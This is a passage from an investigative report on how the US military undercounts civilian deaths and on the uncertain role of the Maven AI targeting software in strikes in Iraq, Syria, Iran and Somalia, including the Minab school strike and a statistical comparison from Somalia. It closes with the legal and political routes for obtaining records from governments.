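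If the command could check 40 reports in a weekend, it could have checked them earlier. But staff can't have investigated each site in that time. They probably compared the reports with strike records, a method that had wrongly ruled out cases in Iraq and Syria. Sometimes a command has no way to receive reports. Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela but learned that US Southern Command had no procedure for accepting it, according to The Intercept.

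### An AI assistant for civilian data

The center developed a prototype AI assistant while it was losing most of its staff. The assistant adds the center's data to AskSage, an Army platform for AI tools, and helps staff analyse where civilians live and which buildings and services they depend on. In an Army exercise, it cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97%. Several more Army units have asked for it.

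Such a tool could prevent deaths by warning planners about a school that an old map showed as a barracks, but the exercise result measures only speed. The assistant doesn't do the missing investigators' job, because knowing who lives near a target doesn't establish who died there. If the military saved the assistant's output, investigators could compare the number of people planners expected in a building with the number of reported deaths.

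### Who gains from a low count

The unit that ordered a strike has the most direct interest in a low count, because its members may face discipline or have to live with having killed a family. At Baghuz, the unit that ordered the strike also assessed it. Commanders benefit from low counts too, because civilian deaths can bring investigations and tighter rules on when they may attack. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the center before losing his job in the cuts, told ProPublica that every command's "initial gut response" is to deny killing civilians. Bryant now publicly criticizes the Pentagon, but he attributes this response to commanders' pride in their precision and moral authority, which could produce sincere denials as well as dishonest ones.

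Elected leaders benefit from low tolls, which make a war easier to defend. John Brennan's claim that drones had caused no civilian deaths served that purpose. A week after the Minab strike, President Trump said, without providing evidence, that Iran had bombed the school. The next day, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school. The United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

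Allies and software suppliers also benefit from a low count, although the argument here rests on their incentives, not on known cases of tampering. A government that lends bases or aircraft to a campaign faces fewer questions at home if the joint toll is low. A company that sells targeting software can use a low toll to win its next contract. If it also operates the system, as Palantir does with Maven, it may hold logs that could prove the toll wrong.

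### Pressures in the other direction

Outside counts can be too high, so they could exceed the official count even if it were correct. Armed groups have reason to inflate tolls or describe dead fighters as farmers, because reports of dead civilians turn people against their enemy. Fighters who hide among civilians also make the dead harder to classify.

Residents who fear an armed group may keep quiet about fighters among the dead. Fear can also lower a count, as when a family doesn't report a son's death because the authorities might call him a militant. Compensation gives some people a reason to exaggerate, though US payments were small. Records that The Intercept obtained list 45 payments in Kunar province over three years, averaging about $2,600. Monitors compete for press coverage and donations, and a high figure probably attracts more of both. Names, ages and death certificates help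 guard against all these pressures.

Some officers have a practical reason to want accurate counts, because killing civilians can create new enemies. Early in the Afghan war, a business rival falsely identified Haji Matin, a timber trader, as a militant. US forces bombed his home and killed several members of his family, and Matin became a powerful insurgent leader. General Stanley McChrystal, who later commanded US and NATO forces there, estimated that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies.

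In early 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the civilian protection staff, keep only a small office in Washington or end the programme. None chose to end it. Nine picked the 65% cut, which kept the most staff of the three options, and two asked to keep the whole programme, according to Defense One. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target, but the Army's civilian leadership favoured ending the programme. Other critics argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate.

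The commanders' answers are good evidence that they valued the work, but not that they wanted to publish its results. An officer can want an accurate internal count to help avoid future mistakes and still prefer a low public count.

### How a missed death becomes a success

An undercount also distorts the records a military uses to judge its own methods. The 70% success rate for Haymaker's air strikes is 19 "jackpots", or killings of the intended target, divided by 27 missions. A strike that killed the intended man and ten bystanders would count the same as one that killed only him.

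The label could also hide a mistaken identity. In November 2012 a drone killed a man whom analysts believed to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The military's summary recorded one enemy killed while his identity was still unconfirmed. NATO later announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib in an operation that apparently took place days after the strike. The Intercept could not determine whether NATO had misdescribed the drone strike or the drone had killed someone else.

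The effect of such records on an AI system is inferred here, not documented. Suppose a military compares two targeting programs, each used for 1,000 strikes. Program A picks the wrong target 100 times, always in the open, and video reveals 90 of those mistakes. Program B picks the wrong target 200 times, always inside buildings, and video reveals only 20.

| | Wrong targets | Mistakes recorded | Recorded success rate | True success rate |
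|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 100 | 90 | 91% | 90% |
| Program B | 200 | 20 | 98% | 80% |

Program B makes twice as many mistakes but looks better in the records. A military that used these records to choose between programs would favour the one whose mistakes were hardest to see.

Training on the records could make the problem worse. Program B's data would include 180 wrong targets marked as correct, and a new model might learn that a house where many people sleep is probably a headquarters. Testing the model on other strikes from the same records would not expose the error, because their labels would be wrong in the same way. Evidence from outside the records, such as visits to a random sample of sites, could expose it.

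Late corrections help only if somebody adds them to the training data. The source of the Drone Papers told The Intercept that analysts sometimes discovered, months or years later, that the phone they had been tracking belonged to the target's mother. Any model trained in the meantime would have learned from data containing the error.

### Motive or neglect

Most of the documented errors look like neglect. In the files from Iraq and Syria, staff rejected allegations because they couldn't find a town under its usual spelling or couldn't open a video link. Someone trying to hide deaths could have done so without leaving such a clear record of poor work. Under the rules, allegations rejected after these careless searches added no deaths to the official count.

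The evidence of motive is stronger for public statements. After the 2017 raid in Yemen, the military's internal estimate of civilian deaths was higher than its public figure. Officials also kept repeating Brennan's claim of zero after the CIA had reportedly recorded a civilian casualty. A lack of information alone can't explain either case, although one part of a government may not know what another has found.

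When leaders know about a problem and leave it in place, it is harder to tell neglect from intent. The DoD Office of Inspector General notes that nine studies from 2013 to 2022 informed the action plan, which adopted 61 of their 68 recommendations, so the Pentagon knew much of what was wrong before it dismantled the programme. Hegseth's stated aim was "maximum lethality", and he reportedly regarded the focus on protecting civilians as "woke". That suggests he gave civilian harm a low priority, but it does not prove he wanted false figures.

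If the Pentagon restores the 70 posts, the results will help show how much of the undercount was due to understaffing. If understaffing was a major cause, the new investigators will probably clear the backlog and accept some allegations that the military had rejected or ignored. If they keep rejecting well-documented cases without contacting witnesses, understaffing will no longer be a good explanation.

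## Finding out whether AI was used and whether it changed the harm

Even a complete and honest count of civilian deaths would not show what role AI played in them. To find out, investigators can trace the decision behind a single strike and look for where AI contributed, or compare many strikes that used AI with many that did not. The US military rarely discloses which of its strikes used AI, so both approaches have relied on officials' remarks, leaks and one journalist's book.

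### A student in al-Qaim

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three people at a US base in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the night's targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), this was the US military's first public statement linking AI to individual strikes.

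The military acknowledged the death separately and slowly. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that a civilian harm report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians, and that another in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man. Airwars identified him and traced his family, who had received a two-line condolence letter that did not describe the strike. Airwars and The Independent could then connect the admission with Moore's remark, and they published their findings in March 2026, more than two years after the strike.

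Central Command first told them that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had no way of knowing whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

A finding of "no indication" means little if nobody looked, and Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. The claim to have no way of knowing is odd, because Central Command had announced the operation and presumably kept a list of its targets, which staff could compare with the car's location. The military may instead lack a record of which targets Maven helped to find. Jessica Dorsey, who studies the law of AI warfare at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the reply implies the military cannot trace the intelligence that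 led to a strike.

Proof that Maven had found the car would still not show that the software made a mistake. Al-Rawi was beside the car, not in it, and Central Command has not explained whom the missile was meant to kill. If the car was a lawful target, the failure may have been that nobody noticed a bystander. Central Command maintains that its analysts made no errors in vetting the target or estimating the expected civilian harm. The evidence shows only that the US military accepted that it had killed a civilian during an operation for which AI had helped find the targets, according to one of its senior officials.

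### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, helicopters attacked a vehicle carrying three men who had finished a day's work at an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

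Barakat told NPR his story within weeks. The military rejected his claim, then opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. During that time, outsiders had no reason to think that software was involved.

Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), combines Manson's account with Barakat's. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack.

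On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to treat labourers as a threat, and nothing published so far indicates that Maven labelled them as fighters. But if Maven had not detected the vehicle, the commander might never have known about it, and the men might have got home. AI can therefore contribute to civilian deaths without making an error, and a test based only on wrong labels would count the Barisha detection as a success.

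Two parts of this reconstruction need more evidence. Manson's book is the only known source for Maven's role. Shabibi also treats the vehicle that Maven detected as the one Barakat was in. That is likely given the place and the order of events, but the time and coordinates of the detection are not public. The software's log, if the military kept it, would settle both points.

Older files can also be wrong about whether AI was used. An investigator who examined the Barisha strike in 2020 would have found no sign of AI, but an entry of "AI not used" would have been false. Manson reports that Maven arrived in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, so "unknown" is the safer entry for any strike there after that date.

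### The school in Minab

The public learned much more, and sooner, about the strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026. Outsiders identified the probable weapon in less than two weeks. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from 10:23 that morning showing the school still intact. Iranian officials put the strike at 10:45. A video that an Iranian news agency published on 8 March shows a missile with the wings and fins of an American Tomahawk hitting the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The next day, state television published pictures of fragments that looked like parts of a Tomahawk.

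Amnesty limited its claims to what this evidence could support. The missile in the video did not hit the school, and Amnesty could not verify that the fragments came from there. It also could not confirm the official toll of 168, because it had no access to the site and Iran had shut down the internet. Amnesty later reported 156 dead, including more than 120 children.

The damage suggested that the missile had not gone astray. The collapsed roof indicated a strike from above, and the school was about 74 metres from the nearest building hit in the compound, a large miss for a guided missile. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school had been the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US State Department rejected the mission's report. The mission's conclusion matters for the question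 of AI because a malfunction would largely clear the people and software that chose the target.

Old satellite images suggested why someone might have targeted the school. In 2013 the building stood inside the compound. By October 2016 new walls separated it from the rest, and it had three entrances of its own. By 2018 its walls and grounds were painted like those of other local schools. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a US military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) adds that the attack was reportedly based on outdated targeting data.

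Outsiders had by then established much of what happened, but not what the software did. The images showed a new wall, but only the military could see how its database described the building behind it.

### The analyst's warning

Current and former officials gradually described that database to reporters. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database at the centre of the system dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

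The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If that is right, it dated from about 2019, when the dividing walls had been up for more than two years and the playground markings were visible, so it may have been recent enough to show a school. In that case the label was outdated rather than the imagery, and the failure was that nobody compared the two.

Reporters also found that the military had been slow to investigate. Analysts normally assess a strike's results in up to three stages. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that staff had completed two of them within a week and found the United States responsible. In the remaining stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, a delay Cohen's sources called unprecedented for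 such a notable strike.

A US official told Cohen that a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that review. The general submitted findings in April, but Central Command held on to them. The official said this was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's sources suspected another motive, because a year earlier a similar assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director had later lost his job. Both explanations may be partly true.

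In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold them until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The findings were apparently still unpublished in early December.

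### What Bloomberg's sources said about Maven

Detailed claims about Maven's part in the strike appeared in September, almost seven months later. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) later summarised Bloomberg's account.

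The officials described several failures that compounded each other. The intelligence was out of date. The Pentagon had cut most of its civilian protection staff, and none of the remaining staff reviewed the site before the attack. Commanders had ordered an extensive opening assault, so staff had far less time per target than in earlier wars. Using Maven, they did hours of work on proposed target lists in minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

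Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests that the earlier version lacked a check that some of its users thought it performed, though it doesn't prove that the software was defective.

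Erfan's headline goes further than these findings. The officials described excessive reliance on AI as one contributing factor, and the Pentagon has published nothing that blames AI. The sources had first-hand knowledge of an inquiry into their own institution, so some may have had an interest in where the blame fell. Commanders would benefit from a focus on the software, and its supplier would benefit if the focus were on commanders instead. The reported details are specific enough to check against the inquiry's report, if the Pentagon ever releases it.

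### Software error, bad data or haste

"AI caused the strike" can describe quite different failures, and each would leave different traces.

| Failure | Example | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The software makes an error | A model labels a playground as a vehicle park | The model's output, next to the image it received |
| The software passes on bad data | A target list repeats a wrong database entry | The entry, its date and whoever last checked it |
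| People misread a correct detection | A commander takes labourers' transport for a threat | The detection, and the stated reason for attacking |
| People act in haste | Staff skip a check or dismiss a warning | Time spent on each target, and warnings shown and dismissed |

Bad data is the best-supported explanation for Minab, since several news organisations with different sources described the outdated database entry, which already listed the school as a military building. No public evidence shows that a model independently misclassified the school.

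Some evidence also points to haste. Cohen's sources told CNN that databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". Vetting a target is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder notes that it is still unclear whether anyone did it.

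CNN's sources described warnings that commanders ignored, whereas Bloomberg's described staff who waited for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be right if Maven imported the database entries without their warnings, which would be a fault in how the military or its contractors had connected the systems. Both could also be right if senior commanders saw the warnings but junior staff did not and relied on Maven, in which case the main failure would be human. A record of what appeared on each person's screen would distinguish between these two explanations.

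Another test is to ask whether the strike would still have happened if one fact had been different. The school would probably have survived if the database entry had been correct, or if somebody had looked carefully at a recent image. Without Maven, the compound could easily have been on the target list anyway, though perhaps not on the first day, because the database listed it as an Iranian naval facility. Since any of several steps could have prevented the deaths, there is no meaningful way to assign AI a percentage of the blame.

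Maven may still have contributed to the haste. People ordered the opening assault, but they could hardly have prepared 1,000 targets for a single day that quickly without software. But better software might have saved the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could send doubtful sites to a human reviewer. Minab is therefore stronger evidence against the way Central Command used Maven than against AI in targeting generally. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

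It is also easier to establish that AI was involved at Minab than to say how. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran. If so, it probably supported this one, but it probably also supported thousands of strikes that hit their intended targets, so its use alone doesn't show whether it contributed to the harm.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike, however well explained, cannot show whether AI makes civilian harm more or less common. That requires comparing many strikes. The most direct public attempt uses Airwars' records from Somalia, where, by Manson's account, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after, and published the results with Airwars and also with The Intercept, in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny's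 *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) repeats the main figures. The deaths per strike and the approximate number of harmful strikes in the table are calculated from these figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
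| Share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Approximate number of such strikes | 9 | 32 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from a rise in deaths per strike, which happened because harmful strikes made up a larger share of the total. Harmful strikes do not appear to have become deadlier, since they averaged about 2.8 deaths before and 2.5 after.

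The harm rate rose from about 14% to 21%. To see whether chance could explain that, a statistician can divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by luck:

z = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the harm rates before and after, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of strikes, and *p* is the rate for both periods together, 41 out of 217. This gives:

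z = (0.209 − 0.141) ÷ √[0.189 × 0.811 × (1/64 + 1/153)] ≈ 1.2

By convention, a z-score below 1.96 is considered consistent with chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 24% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

The counts of harmful strikes are reconstructed from rounded fractions, but small corrections would not change the result. With 9 harmful strikes before Maven, there would have to be at least 41 after it, rather than 32, to pass the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The real uncertainty is larger if the strikes were clustered, as those in Khan and Gopal's sample were.

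The comparison is too small to show whether the harm rate changed or stayed the same. An investigator would need about 480 strikes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 14% to 21%. The increase in strikes from 64 to 153, however, is far too large to be explained by chance.

### How good the Somalia counts are

The test assumes the counts are correct, but monitors disagree about them. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents it graded fair or confirmed. The minimums for Shabibi's two periods alone add up to 104, so his comparison probably includes allegations with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has since added or regraded cases. The US military had accepted only five deaths.

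New America's estimate is also much lower than Airwars'. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites New America's count of 6 to 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's first term. Airwars' minimum for two years of that term alone is 79. The two monitors' counts differ by more than the change the comparison is meant to measure.

It is also not always clear who carried out a strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate there, so a Somali official's mention of "international partners" does not establish that the aircraft was American. But too strict a standard for attributing strikes to the United States can leave out American ones, because covert American strikes have sometimes been mistaken for someone else's.

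These errors would matter less if they were equally common in both periods. But if monitors missed more of the harmless strikes before 2017, the harm rate calculated for that period is too high and the real increase was larger than it appears. If journalists and rights groups looked harder for casualties after 2017, some of the apparent increase comes from better reporting. Airwars could check by repeating the comparison with only the strikes the US military declared, and again with only the incidents graded "fair" or "confirmed".

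### What else changed in 2017

Even perfect counts might not show whether AI changed the harm, because something else that affects harm may have changed at about the same time. This problem is called confounding. In Somalia, for example, the rules for attacking changed nine months before Maven arrived.

President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). The White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group. Previously, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack in advance. According to Shabibi's investigation, officers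 lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

These changes could have produced the whole pattern without any software, because a wider definition of the enemy allows more strikes and a lower standard of certainty allows riskier ones. The Intercept (2023) reconstructed one attack under the loosened rules in which a US task force rushed to strike and mistook a woman and a child for an adult man.

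Confounding could also have hidden a benefit from Maven. If the new rules had doubled the harm rate from 14% to 28%, and Maven had then cut it by a quarter, to 21%, Airwars would have recorded the same figures. The comparison therefore cannot show whether Maven increased or reduced harm.

Other evidence gives little reason to expect a large benefit from the early software. Bot Mutiny cites Manson's finding that the first Maven models were at times less than 10% accurate, though that figure is not specific to Somalia. Inside Story's review of her book notes that Maven's developers mainly wanted to prevent soldiers' deaths and seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. A Palantir spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology was critical to protecting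 civilians, but the published response contains no casualty figures.

In Somalia, Airwars recorded many more strikes and civilian deaths after Maven arrived. The harm rate may have risen, and there is no sign that it fell. How much of this was due to Maven is unknown. Shabibi's headline is correct that deaths rose after Maven arrived, but he concedes in the article that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon discloses so little.

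### A stronger comparison

Airwars could already improve the comparison by dividing it into three periods. The two years before Maven contain roughly 15 months under the old rules and nine months under the new ones. Comparing those nine months with the two years after Maven's arrival would keep the main rule change from affecting the result. But the sample would be small. If 30 of the 64 earlier strikes fell within the nine months, the harm rates would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

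The larger weakness is that nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 later strikes used Maven. If Maven contributed to a quarter of them and doubled the harm rate in those strikes from 14% to 28%, the overall rate would rise only to 17.5%, and an investigator could easily miss a serious problem.

Better evidence requires a list of individual strikes that records whether each one used AI and for what. The simplest way to produce this list would be to require staff to record AI use at the time of each strike. The list should also include the type of target, the surroundings, the weapon, the rules in force and whether staff planned the strike in advance or called it in urgently. Without these details, a comparison between AI and non-AI strikes can make AI appear to reduce harm when it increases it, or the reverse, as this invented example shows.

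| | Strikes with AI | Harmful | Strikes without AI | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 800 | 200 (25%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Planned | 200 | 16 (8%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 216 (22%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

In this example, AI lowers the harm rate for both urgent and planned strikes, but the overall rate is higher with AI because staff used it mostly for urgent strikes, which are more dangerous to civilians. If they had used it mostly on isolated military bases, AI could have looked safer than it was. The investigator therefore has to compare strikes of the same urgency in similarly crowded places. The people who look for casualties should not know which strikes used AI, so that they search equally hard in both groups.

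If units received the software at different times, an investigator could also compare those that had it with those still waiting for it. Suppose the harm rate rose by 7 percentage points in a unit that had just received Maven and by 5 points over the same months in a similar unit without it. Maven's estimated effect would be the difference, 2 points. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of a rule change that applied to both units. It assumes that their harm rates would have moved in parallel without Maven, which the investigator can partly check by seeing whether they did so in earlier years.

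The Iran campaign had more than enough strikes for such a comparison, but if Maven supported nearly all of them, hardly any were made without AI. An investigator would instead have to compare the different ways staff used Maven. They could compare targets that Maven proposed with targets that were already on a list and that Maven only displayed, or strikes that a person reviewed for several minutes with strikes approved in seconds. Both comparisons depend on logs that the public has never seen.

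DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counts 106 strikes in Somalia that US Africa Command had acknowledged in 2026 by 3 December. But in 2025 the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm, so an investigator who wanted to extend Airwars' comparison to these strikes would have no official account of whom they killed.

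## Getting records out of governments

Governments hold the files behind official casualty counts and the logs that would show which strikes used AI. Outsiders can seek these records through courts, legislators, inspectors, allied governments and international bodies, or receive them from an insider, but few of these routes can force a government to hand anything over.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can compel | How long it takes |
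|---|---|---|---|
| US freedom of information request | Almost anyone, in any country | Existing records, unless an exemption applies | 20 working days by law, often years in practice |
| Reporting law | A legislature | Published totals | Yearly, often late |
| Legislative committee | Its members | Testimony and documents, if the majority agrees | Weeks for a briefing, longer for a subpoena |
| Inspector general | The inspector general, sometimes after a complaint | The department's files and contractors' records | Months to years |
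| National commission of inquiry | A government or parliament | Whatever its mandate allows | Four years for Hawija |
| UN expert or commission | The UN Human Rights Council | Nothing from an unwilling state | Months to years |
| International Criminal Court | Its prosecutor, a member state or the UN Security Council | Cooperation from member states | Years |
| Leak | An insider | Nothing | Unpredictable |

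### Suing for records

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a requester can sue if an agency misses its deadline. The agency can withhold nine kinds of information, including properly classified secrets, and it does not have to create new records or answer questions.

In 2010, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, asked four agencies for records on drone killings. According to the ACLU, the Defense, Justice and State departments released some records and withheld others, but the CIA refused to confirm or deny that its drone programme existed. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. It is meant for cases in which even an ordinary refusal would reveal a secret. For example, an agency that says it is withholding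 40 files on a strike has admitted an interest in that strike.

The ACLU sued, lost, and won on appeal in March 2013, after President Obama and other senior officials had spoken publicly about drone strikes. The Department of Justice's *ACLU v. CIA* (2013) reports the court's finding that, after those statements, it was "neither logical nor plausible" for the CIA to claim that admitting an interest in the strikes would reveal anything new. But the Los Angeles Times' *Federal court rejects CIA’s denial of drone strikes as ‘fiction’* (2013) notes that the judges did not order the release of any particular document. The CIA then acknowledged that it held thousands of relevant records but withheld them as classified. The appeal court accepted this in 2016, so six years of litigation had not produced a CIA casualty file.

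In related suits, the ACLU and the New York Times had more success getting legal documents. They obtained the Justice Department's memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, and Obama's rules for strikes outside war zones. Those records show the standard officials were supposed to apply, but not who the strikes killed.

The 2013 ruling could help an investigator who is looking for records of AI use. A Glomar response fails if an official has already acknowledged the information, although courts require the acknowledgement to be specific and don't count leaks. Schuyler Moore's statement that computer vision helped find targets on the night of the al-Qaim strike would make it hard for Central Command to refuse to say whether it has any AI records from that night. An investigator could use Cameron Stanley's sworn declaration about Grok in the same way for strikes in Iran.

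Requests for routine paperwork have revealed more about casualties. GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths* describes how Azmat Khan began with a single civilian harm assessment of a strike in northern Iraq. The assessment recorded what analysts had seen and how they had interpreted it, including a note that opening gates was an Islamic State tactic. Once Khan knew that such assessments existed and what they contained, she filed requests and a lawsuit for the rest. The Times obtained 1,311, fewer than half of the known total.

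A Dutch journalist, Ben Meindertsma, used the same law to investigate his own country's air force. He sued the Pentagon in 2019 for records on a June 2015 strike on Hawija, Iraq. In the military's reply, McKean (2020), a US general, reported that Central Command had found 137 pages and one video. It released parts of 73 pages and withheld the other 64 and the video, citing military plans, intelligence sources, foreign governments' information and the privacy of personnel.

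Even a heavily censored page can contain useful information. U.S. Central Command's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* covers a strike that killed at least 70 civilians. One page records that the CIA, relying on four human sources, agreed that the target was probably linked to Islamic State but noted the potential for collateral damage.

### A duty to publish, and its repeal

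When a government is required to publish figures, outsiders don't have to sue for them. On 1 July 2016 President Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish each year the number of US strikes outside areas of active hostilities and the number of combatants and non-combatants killed in them. The director had to include strikes by the CIA as well as the military, and address differences from credible outside reports. The order led to two releases, one for 2009 to 2015 and one for 2016.

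The Trump administration did not publish the figures for 2017, which were due in May 2018. In March 2019 President Trump revoked the reporting duty, which his officials called superfluous. A law already required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress, but it covers only military operations. If the CIA repeated its Pakistan campaign today, neither the order nor the law would require anyone to publish a death toll.

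A president can revoke an order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Even under a law that requires death totals, though, officials decide which deaths to call civilian. It would be harder for them to mislead the public if they had to publish a list of strikes with dates and places.

### Briefings behind closed doors

Legislators can see secrets that no court would release. In 2012 Senator Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said its staff had held 28 monthly meetings to review drone strike records. The following year she said civilian deaths from the strikes had typically been in single digits each year. The government later published a minimum civilian death count for 2009 to 2015 that averages about nine a year, which fits her statement. But the committee's figures came from the executive branch, so the two may agree only because Feinstein had already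 seen the government's count.

A closed briefing can also leave legislators unsure what they have learned. In June 2017 the head of the Dutch armed forces briefed members of parliament in confidence about possible civilian deaths from Dutch air strikes. The next day the press reported that prosecutors were examining four cases, and several members said they had not known this. According to the Dutch commission that later investigated the Hawija strike (Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija, 2025), one member complained at a debate less than two weeks later of hearing about it through the media, and another who had been in the same briefing objected that it had been discussed at length. The briefing had given no locations, dates or casualty numbers for the four cases, so members could not have checked what they heard even if they had been free to discuss it.

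In April 2018 ministers published short descriptions of the four cases, again without places or dates. One was a strike on a supposed Islamic State headquarters that turned out to be a house. This was the bombing of the Razzo family's home in Mosul, which Khan and Gopal had described in detail five months earlier. The Netherlands later accepted responsibility. An official summary without places or dates can therefore be valuable if outsiders already have good incident records to match it with.

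A US congressional committee can subpoena documents, hold public hearings and withhold funding until an agency answers. These powers usually depend on the majority party, which may not want to embarrass a president of its own party. A demand from individual members does not have the same force, as the withheld Minab inquiry has shown.

### The inspector general and the boat strikes

An inspector general works inside the government but has some independence from the officials under review. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand internal files and subpoena contractors' records. The defense secretary can block an investigation to protect national security, but must explain the decision to Congress.

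In May 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General opened a review of targeting by US Southern Command, which runs military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. The command had been attacking boats it accused of smuggling drugs. The memo announcing the review, *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), says the aim is to determine whether staff followed the military's six-phase targeting cycle. Finley (2026), in *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America*, reports that the attacks had by then killed at least 193 people and that the military had provided no evidence that any of the boats carried drugs. The inspector general started the review without being asked, set no date for finishing it and will not examine whether the strikes were legal.

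The review should give inspectors access to records that outsiders can't get, including the intelligence behind each target and any assessment made afterwards. But staff can complete all six phases of the procedure and still kill the wrong person. A finding that they followed it would not show that the dead were smugglers unless the inspectors also tested the intelligence.

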